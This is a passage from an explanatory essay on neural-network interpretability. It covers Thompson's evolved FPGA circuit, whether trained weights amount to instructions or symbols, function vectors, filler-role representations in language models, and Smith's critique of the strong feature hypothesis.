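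Thompson began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a circuit. A computer loaded each circuit onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of two tones, and gave a higher score the more the average output voltage differed between the tones. It then kept the best circuit unchanged and made the other 49 by combining and mutating the more successful ones. After 5,000 generations, or two to three weeks, the best circuit seemed to do the task perfectly. Its output was low for the 1 kHz tone and high for the other. Some earlier circuits had done the reverse, which didn't matter because the score depended only on the size of the difference.

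To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without affecting the circuit's behaviour, which left only 32. A few of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse if he fixed them. He suggests that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers intended the cells to be logic gates, which switch cleanly between 0 and 1, but the circuit relied on continuous changes in voltage that digital designers try to exclude. Thompson concludes that it was not using the cells for logic.

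The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it evolved. When Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the circuit began to make mistakes. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but it recovered perfect performance after only another 100 generations.

A circuit designer divides a circuit into parts she can understand individually and restricts how they affect each other, then does the same at larger scales. Thompson points out that evolution doesn't need these divisions or restrictions, because selection depends only on how the whole circuit behaves. If we had analysed his evolved circuit as a set of logic gates, following the chip's manual, we would have missed some of the causes of its behaviour.

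Most trained networks can't surprise us in quite this way. Training adjusts the weights within a calculation we can write down, and engineers design chips to carry out that calculation reliably. We can copy the weights to a different chip and get practically the same answers, so we don't need to look for leaks through the power supply. In this respect, a network's architecture is a better "virtual machine" than Thompson's cells were.

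Something similar can still happen within the calculation, because a trained network can use a component for a purpose nobody planned. For example, people often place a special token at the beginning of a text to mark where it starts. Lindner and colleagues used this token as a default for attention heads to attend to when no other position is relevant, and they note that trained models sometimes do much the same. Someone who knew only that the token marks the start of the text would misunderstand those heads. However, a network can also have distinct parts that nobody designed. The trained equality networks had separate variables for the two comparisons, although nobody had trained them to keep the comparisons apart.

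### Would biology be a better comparison?

Since training resembles evolution more than programming, some researchers prefer to compare networks with organisms. Lindsey and colleagues put "biology" in the title of their paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku and hypothesise that features are basic units of the model, as cells are of living things. But they also say that their goal is to "reverse engineer" such models. Gurnee and colleagues draw a parallel with theories of how neurons in the brain encode what we perceive. One neuron might respond to a single thing, such as pictures of Jennifer Aniston, or a small group of neurons might encode it together, or a whole region might be involved. Gurnee and colleagues compare superposition with encoding by a small group.

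Naomi Saphra, another interpretability researcher, thinks the field should learn from evolutionary biology instead. She told Quanta Magazine (2025), adapting a remark by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, that nothing in AI makes sense "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", the method that adjusts the weights. Goose bumps do little for us now, but biologists explain them by our ancestors' thick hair, which stood up in the cold. A component of a network might similarly be left over from early in training. If we looked only at the finished weights and assumed every part had a function, we might wrongly assign it one.

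Biology also shows that we can explain how a part works without assuming that somebody planned it. Biologists can say what an organ such as the heart does and when it is failing. But the comparison with biology is limited too, because researchers have much fuller access to a network than biologists have to an animal. People also choose what a network is trained to do, unlike in evolution, which has no chosen goal.

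Training a network may be more like breeding dogs than designing a machine. A breeder who wants good sheepdogs chooses which dogs to breed, but she doesn't design the circuits in their brains and may know nothing about them. Her aims explain why the dogs herd sheep so well, but not how a dog's brain distinguishes a sheep from a goat, or whether it does.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a division of labour along these lines, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and a new field, "learning mechanics", as its physics. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. The proposed theory would similarly use equations like the learning rule above to predict broad facts about training, such as how a network's performance depends on its size. The paper argues that the only obstacle is the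 complexity of training.

Lillicrap and Kording had warned against the comparison with a gas, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be unique. This is a fair objection to expecting a short description of everything a trained network has learned, but it has less force against a theory of averages. Such a theory can describe how quickly the loss falls without describing what the network has learned about Texas, so we can't use it to find out which features represent Texas or whether any do. It might still predict what kinds of structure to expect, such as whether training tends to produce linear representations. That would give researchers some of the background knowledge that reverse engineers get from knowing how programmers work.

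### What we can still infer

Some inferences we make about designed machines also hold for a trained network, because they concern parts that people designed. In many language models, the architecture prevents a position from receiving any information from later positions. If someone claims that such a model interpreted the third word by looking at the tenth, we can reject the claim without an experiment. We also know which token each output stands for, because people assigned it.

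Other inferences don't depend on there being a designer. A reverse engineer works out what a variable is for from how the rest of the program uses it, and Olah says its meaning ultimately comes from that use, even when the programmer has named it. Researchers can do the same with a network by changing an internal state and observing what follows, as they did when they swapped the "Texas" and "California" features. The swap would be equally good evidence about the model's mechanism if a programmer had written the weights.

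But a reverse engineer can also use what a sensible programmer would have done as evidence, and here the comparison fails. If a program needs to sort a list and part of it looks like a standard sorting method, she can be fairly confident that it is one before checking every line. In a network, the standard method is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't become more probable just because it is how we would have solved the problem. It may be right, as it was for the equality task, but the compressed transformer departed from its program while still sorting almost perfectly, and Thompson's circuit shows how different the result of an unsupervised search can be from anything an engineer would consider.

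Finding a function in a program usually suggests that somebody wanted it there, though compilers and standard libraries add plenty of code that has little to do with the program's task. Finding a direction in a network that varies with some property is weaker evidence that the direction has a purpose. The variation might be a by-product of another calculation, like the correlation between the activity of the chip's transistors and pixel brightness.

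We also can't assume that changing one part of a trained network will leave the others unaffected. An engineer who corrects the tax rate in a well-written program can expect the rest of it to work as before, because its programmers designed it that way. The weights that make a model name the wrong capital may also help it do something unrelated, so researchers who edit them have to test for side effects, without a design document that shows where to look.

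## Does a trained network contain symbols and instructions in the strict sense?

Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled binary, which consists largely of instructions. If the two correspond exactly, a trained network is full of instructions that nobody wrote. To check, we need to compare what a processor does with an instruction and what a network does with a weight.

### Stored programs and wiring

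Suppose a simple computer has the numbers 3 and 17 next to each other in its memory, and 3 is its code for "add". When the processor reaches the 3, its circuits connect the adder, and it adds the contents of location 17 to a running total. The stored number selects the operation, so if we change the 3 to a 4, the processor might instead subtract or jump to another part of the program.

A weight is part of the operation a network performs and doesn't select which operation that is. If a neuron receives an activation of 5 through a weight of 0.6, that connection contributes 3 to the neuron's input. Changing the weight to −0.6 changes the contribution to −3, but the network still multiplies and adds, as it would with any other weight.

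In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) call the weights of an image classifier its "compiled assembly instructions" and compare its neurons to a program's variables. They also compare their work to mapping the connections between neurons in a brain, which fits their method better. To explain a neuron that responds to cars, for example, they pictured what its weights favour at each position in its field of view and found windows above wheels. We can understand the neuron from this without finding anything that reads its weights as instructions. *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper on circuits, also treats weights as connections between features.

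Someone could object that a chip does read the weights, because they are numbers in its memory that it has to fetch before it can multiply by them. Olah's table pairs the architecture with a processor, a virtual machine or an interpreter, which is consistent with this objection. A virtual machine is a program that reads and runs another program's code, so perhaps the architecture is a virtual machine and the weights are the code it runs.

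We can describe a network like this, but only if the code has a single kind of instruction, "multiply by this number and add". By that standard, the 2 in a program that calculates taxi fares as 3 + 2 × distance is an instruction, though most programmers would call it data. The instructions that the chip fetches multiply whole blocks of numbers, and they stay the same when we replace the weights with others of the same shape.

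In *Inexplicit Information* (1986), the philosopher Robert Cummins discusses a chess system that he calls CHESS. If CHESS runs on an ordinary computer, its program may be in a file on a disk, but the computer's interpreter, not CHESS, reads that file. If engineers hardwired CHESS instead, the circuits would embody the program and nothing would read it. Similarly, the chip that runs a neural network reads the weights, but the network doesn't. An engineer could build the same network from resistors, since the current through a resistor is the voltage multiplied by a fixed number, its conductance. Nothing would then read the weights, although the activations would be practically the same.

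The comparison with a virtual machine therefore doesn't show that a trained network contains instructions. Weights do resemble a program in that they set up a general-purpose machine to do one job, which is why Lindner and colleagues could compile programs into them. But the resulting weights don't consist of instructions, even though the original program did.

### Reading weights as text

If weights were like program text, a reader who knew the language might be able to work out what they do. In 2026 Takehi and colleagues reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights and name the game it had learned, and could repair a failing control network by editing 3.5% of its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested whether a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, could read weights, by giving it every weight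 of some small image classifiers as plain text, with no way to run them.

One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures with four vehicle classes and six animal classes. Claude identified the dataset and found a pattern in the last layer's weights that separates vehicles from animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output numbers. Claude still grouped the outputs correctly, but it named them in the standard order, so it called the aeroplane output "bird". It also guessed CIFAR-10 when he scrambled the weights, and it mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animals.

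Ahmed concludes that Claude was combining local arithmetic with what it remembered about familiar collections, and he found no sign that it followed the calculation from input to output. Most of his results come from single runs, and he doesn't claim to have refuted the report about GPT-6 Astra. Failing to read weights also wouldn't prove that they aren't instructions, because people fail to read binaries too, and binaries are instructions. But Ahmed's relabelling experiment shows how little the weights alone determine the names of the outputs. The same may be true of a program, since we can't tell from a line that prints "2" whether 2 means "bird" or "aeroplane".

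### Rules that nothing reads

A system cannot read every rule it follows. Suppose it reads the rule "If the appliance doesn't start, check the plug". To apply the rule, it has to recognise that the appliance hasn't started and do whatever counts as checking. If it had to read another rule to do that, and a further rule to apply that one, and so on, it would never begin. A processor avoids this regress because its adder adds when current reaches it. Some processors do look up "add" in a more detailed internal table, but the circuits that read the table work without a table of their own.

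Cummins distinguishes executing a rule from representing it. A rubber band, he says, executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch" but represents it only in a degenerate sense. He also thinks the rules a system executes are the more basic part of an explanation, because a system's knowledge can affect its behaviour only through them.

The regress shows that we can't infer that a network contains a rule just because its behavior fits one. Networks could still contain instructions, because a system that works by wiring can be built to read them. A processor is such a system, and in a sense so is a language model. When someone types "Translate this into French", the words are stored as tokens, and the network acts on them. But these instructions come from outside, so we still need to ask whether the network's internal states include anything similar.

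### How researchers extract a function vector

We can get a language model to do a task without naming the task. Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, early:", a capable model will continue with "late", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Something inside the model must distinguish this prompt from one that gives examples of translation.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry much of this difference, and that they could transfer it to other prompts. In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 16 heads in each, they used the following procedure:

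1. They collected prompts with examples of one task, such as giving opposites, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. If it rose from 0.10 to 0.25, the head's score was 0.15.
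3. They averaged these scores over many tasks and prompts, and selected the ten heads with the highest averages.
4. For each task, they added together the average outputs of these ten heads. The total is the *function vector* for that task.

To test a function vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after, averaged over six tasks, including opposites, plurals and capital cities. It covers only questions that the model could answer given ten proper examples.

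| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the vector for French it continued "tous les jours".

The vector seems to do more than make certain words more likely. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector for opposites directly into word probabilities, the top words included "lesser", "counterpart" and "wrong". They then constructed another vector that favoured the same top 100 words, but it produced the right opposite only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original. The original vectors also had much less effect when the researchers added them in late layers, which suggests that they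 set off a calculation in the layers that follow. Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a function reference, which lets a program refer to one of its functions without copying it.

### Is a function vector an instruction?

A function vector resembles an instruction in much the same ways as the dial on a washing machine does. It works in many contexts, it triggers a task without doing it, and the later layers that respond to it are separate from the heads that produce it. But a dial can only select one of the cycles the manufacturer built in, whereas a processor can run new programs because it can follow familiar instructions in a new order.

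Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors combine. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the last country, another is to name the capital of the first, and another is to copy the first. They calculated a vector for naming the capital of the *last* country as

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy.

If this works, the model should answer "Paris". The table shows the percentage of correct answers from using such sums, from using vectors extracted from examples of the combined task, and from simply giving GPT-J ten examples.

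| Task for the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Sum of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name its capital city | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Capitalise it | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Give its past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Translate it into French | 45 | 16 | 6 |

Some combinations therefore work surprisingly well and others hardly at all. Even the successful ones don't specify the order of operations, which a program needs. Reversing the list A, B, C and then dropping its first item gives B, A, but dropping the first item and then reversing gives C, B. Adding a vector for "reverse" to a vector for "drop the first item" produces the same sum in either order, so the sum can't specify which operation comes first.

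Later research also makes function vectors look less like single tokens. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) points out that attention builds a function vector by adding up contributions from the examples in the prompt, and finds that unambiguous examples receive more attention. The model seems to assemble the vector afresh each time, rather than fetching it whole as a processor fetches an instruction. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some of the heads involved work against the correct answer. A group that did this on one task helped the model with the task of giving opposites.

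*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares the heads with the greatest effect on a task with the heads whose outputs stay most similar when the same concept appears in different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The top 20 of each kind had almost no heads in common. The code for "add" is the same wherever it occurs in a program, but the heads with the greatest effect on a task apparently don't have the most consistent outputs. Their outputs must be at least partly consistent, though, since the vectors of Todd and colleagues still worked fairly well with 20 other prompt templates.

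A vector can also make a model perform a task even if the model doesn't use that vector on its own. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trains its vectors directly, and a vector trained this way need not resemble anything the model produces. The procedure with shuffled examples gives better evidence, because it restores outputs that the model's own heads produced. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds such heads differently, by looking for those whose outputs on a task differ most from their usual average.

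Function vectors are therefore the best candidates for internal instructions, but they don't fully meet the strict definition. They are closer to the signals inside a processor after it has decoded an instruction. When the processor reads the code for "add", voltages on certain wires select the adder. These voltages aren't stored, and they disappear when the processor moves to the next instruction. In a language model, the stored tokens are the examples in the prompt, and the function vector seems to play a role similar to the voltages, as part of how the model acts on those examples.

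### Actors and chefs

The problem about order also arises for symbols. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "the actor sees the chef" can also understand "the chef sees the actor", and that this is no accident. They explained it by *constituent structure*. The mental representation of either sentence has parts that represent the actor, the chef and seeing, and mental processes depend on how these parts are arranged. They thought that a neural network would either lack such structure or merely implement a system of symbols.

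The simplest way to represent a sentence in a network is to add up vectors for its words. But if "actor" is (5, 5) and "chef" is (5, −5), they add up to (10, 0) in both "The actor sees the chef" and "The chef sees the actor", leaving out the verb, which is the same in both. To distinguish such sentences, Paul Smolensky proposed giving separate vectors to *fillers*, such as words, and *roles*, such as subject and object. We combine a filler with a role by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, and then add up the combinations. In this example, the subject role could be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role (0.8, −0.6).

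| Sentence | Subject | Object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor sees the chef | (3, 4, 3, 4) | (4, −3, −4, 3) | (7, 1, −1, 7) |
| The chef sees the actor | (3, 4, −3, −4) | (4, −3, 4, −3) | (7, 1, 1, −7) |

The totals are now different, and we can recover the words from them. To find the subject of the first sentence, we take the total two numbers at a time and multiply by the subject role:

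0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 and 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 7 = 5,

which gives (5, 5), the actor. Using the object role gives (5, −5), the chef. A layer of a network can do this easily, because it only involves weighted sums.

A written sentence about the actor contains the word "actor", but in (7, 1, −1, 7) the numbers for the actor and the chef have merged, and we could split the total in countless other ways. A follower of Fodor could therefore say that the parts exist only in our analysis. The obvious reply is that if later layers respond to "actor as subject" regardless of what the object is, then that way of splitting the total describes how the network works, and the others do not.

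### Fillers and roles in language models

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, looked for this structure in trained networks. They gave language models sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs, and recorded the activations at the full stop. They then trained an encoder to predict these activations from the three pairs of words and roles. It calculated

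prediction = W × (sum of filler–role combinations) + b,

where training set the vectors for the fillers and roles, the matrix W and the constant b. The encoder accounted for more than 60% of the variance in all the language models, and more than 90% in models designed to summarise whole sentences as vectors.

They also tested whether the structure affects what the models do. One prompt was "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "actor". To change the answer to "linguist", researchers would normally copy activations from the corresponding prompt about a linguist. Zhang and McCoy instead used the encoder to calculate how changing the subject should alter the activations, then made that change. In three language models, doing this in different places had almost the same effects as copying, with correlations of at least 0.9998.

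This is good evidence that the subject makes a separate contribution that later layers use. It's weaker evidence that the network reuses one "actor" in both roles. The encoder in this experiment had 128 dimensions for fillers and four for roles, but it had to represent only 82 words and three roles. An encoder of this size can give every pairing of word and role its own unrelated vector, so it could fit a network in which "actor as subject" and "actor as object" had nothing in common. The same is true of our small example, which has four possible pairings and four numbers to represent them.

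A better test is to leave out some of the pairings when training the encoder. If the network's representations of different pairings are unrelated, the encoder cannot predict the missing ones. Zhang and McCoy tried this in an exploratory experiment and report that the encoder generalised to the missing pairings. This result is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, because it suggests that the representations of a word in different roles have something in common.

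But the sentences all had the same form, and the researchers specified the roles by hand. In "the chef whom the actor sees will see the linguist", the chef is both the subject of the whole sentence and the object of a clause inside it, so describing it would require roles within roles. Smolensky's method can be extended to such cases, but these experiments don't show whether language models do anything similar. The experiments are evidence of reusable parts in simple sentences, which is some way towards symbols in the strict sense. The trained equality network is weaker evidence for such symbols. Although its algorithm may be called "symbolic", each variable only records whether two objects match, and nothing combines the variables into longer expressions.

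### A queen that comes out early

A system can also follow a rule that doesn't appear in any of its parts as a symbol or instruction. Daniel Dennett described a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who expected this could chase the queen around the board. But the rival program contained nothing like "get the queen out early". Dennett calls this kind of representation *tacit*.

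Cummins quotes the passage and describes several ways this could happen. The program might evaluate moves for its weaker pieces first and turn to the queen only if it found no good move for them. If it scores aggressive moves highly, few moves will score well at the start of the game, so it will reach the queen too soon. Or the program might play for control of the centre with tactics so poor that good opponents can force it to bring out the queen to protect its knights. In that case, Cummins says, the goal of bringing out the queen is the opponent's. He compares this with directions to his house given as a series of left and right turns. The directions lead to the house, but we can't work out where it is from them without following them or using a map.

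Cummins also denies that CHESS *believes* it should deploy the queen even when its program contains the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen", because CHESS only executes the instruction and can't use it in reasoning or check it against evidence. He calls all of these cases inexplicit information.

We could tell some of these causes apart by experiment. If the program stored a goal of moving the queen, we could delete that goal and leave the rest of its play much as it was. If the cause was its preference for aggression, we would have to change how it scores every move to stop the early queen moves. If the cause was the opponent's play, the unchanged program would keep its queen at home against a weaker opponent. In the last two cases, the program has no component that stands for "queen out early". A researcher who searched for one might still find activations from which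 a probe can predict that the queen is about to move, and mistake them for the goal.

### Does everything a network does break down into features?

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used Dennett's idea in a 2024 essay to criticise what he calls the *strong feature hypothesis*. This is roughly the view that a network's computation consists entirely of interacting features, each with its own direction in activation space and a meaning people can understand. If the hypothesis is true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network, and we could check whether a model was safe by going through the list.

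Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts that this shows they represent everything that way. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, had urged caution about smaller claims. He argues that a network's inputs and outputs stand for aspects of the world, as nearly all the variables in a simple regression do, but that the evidence available then gave no general reason to think its hidden units and weights do too. Much of the evidence Smith accepts is more recent, and it concerns directions more than individual units.

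Some of Smith's objections are about meaning. He imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes. It might use six directions and combine them, but a sparse autoencoder with enough units could learn nine features instead, one for each coloured shape, and hide how the model combines them. The same could happen with actors and chefs if we had a separate feature for each word in each role. Features may also have no meaning outside the calculation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and we can't understand the counter by looking for what it represents in the input.

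His main objection is that a network may represent some things only tacitly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other games, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Suppose it chooses one move over another because it has searched 200 moves ahead and found better positions. It will have a state that records its choice, but perhaps none that records the reason, because the reason is the whole search. Similarly, bacteria pass on their genes effectively without representing that goal anywhere. If a language model's goals were tacit in this way, we wouldn't find them on a list of its features.

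Smith also uses a version of the regress. If we explain how a model recognises Arabic by saying that it has an Arabic feature, we still have to explain how the feature recognises Arabic. It might respond only to the letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also be sensitive to grammar, and these would be very different mechanisms. This seems right, but a defender of features can answer that earlier features activate the Arabic feature, still earlier features activate those, and the chain ends at the input tokens, so no feature has to *understand* anything. This explanation does need the weights that connect the features. The regress therefore shows that a list of features is not enough, but it doesn't rule out that a network's calculation consists of features and the connections between them.

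Smith thinks the regress is more damaging than this. Looking back on the essay, he wrote that the objection was probably always fatal to any version of the hypothesis that gives each feature a single meaning, and that he should simply have called the hypothesis wrong. He thinks far fewer researchers hold it now. He still finds sparse autoencoders useful for exploring a network, but no longer sees them as a way to discover its true variables. He stands by the argument about tacit representation, which he acknowledges comes almost entirely from Dennett.

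One reader of the essay asked whether any experiment could distinguish a network that doesn't consist of features from one whose features people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear role in the calculation but can't be described in terms of separate directions would count against the hypothesis. Another reader suggested that the MLPs in a transformer are already such structures. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation, though researchers had hoped to show that MLPs mostly work on directions too and that the rest behaves like noise. Someone else noted that the hypothesis, as stated, doesn't require the operations on these directions to be linear, and it rules out very little if they can be arbitrarily complicated.

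The small handmade equality network may represent something only tacitly. It misjudges two unequal pairs exactly when one difference is more than 199 times the other, but no variable among its thirteen and no single weight stands for 199. Someone could therefore list all of its features correctly and still miss this limit.
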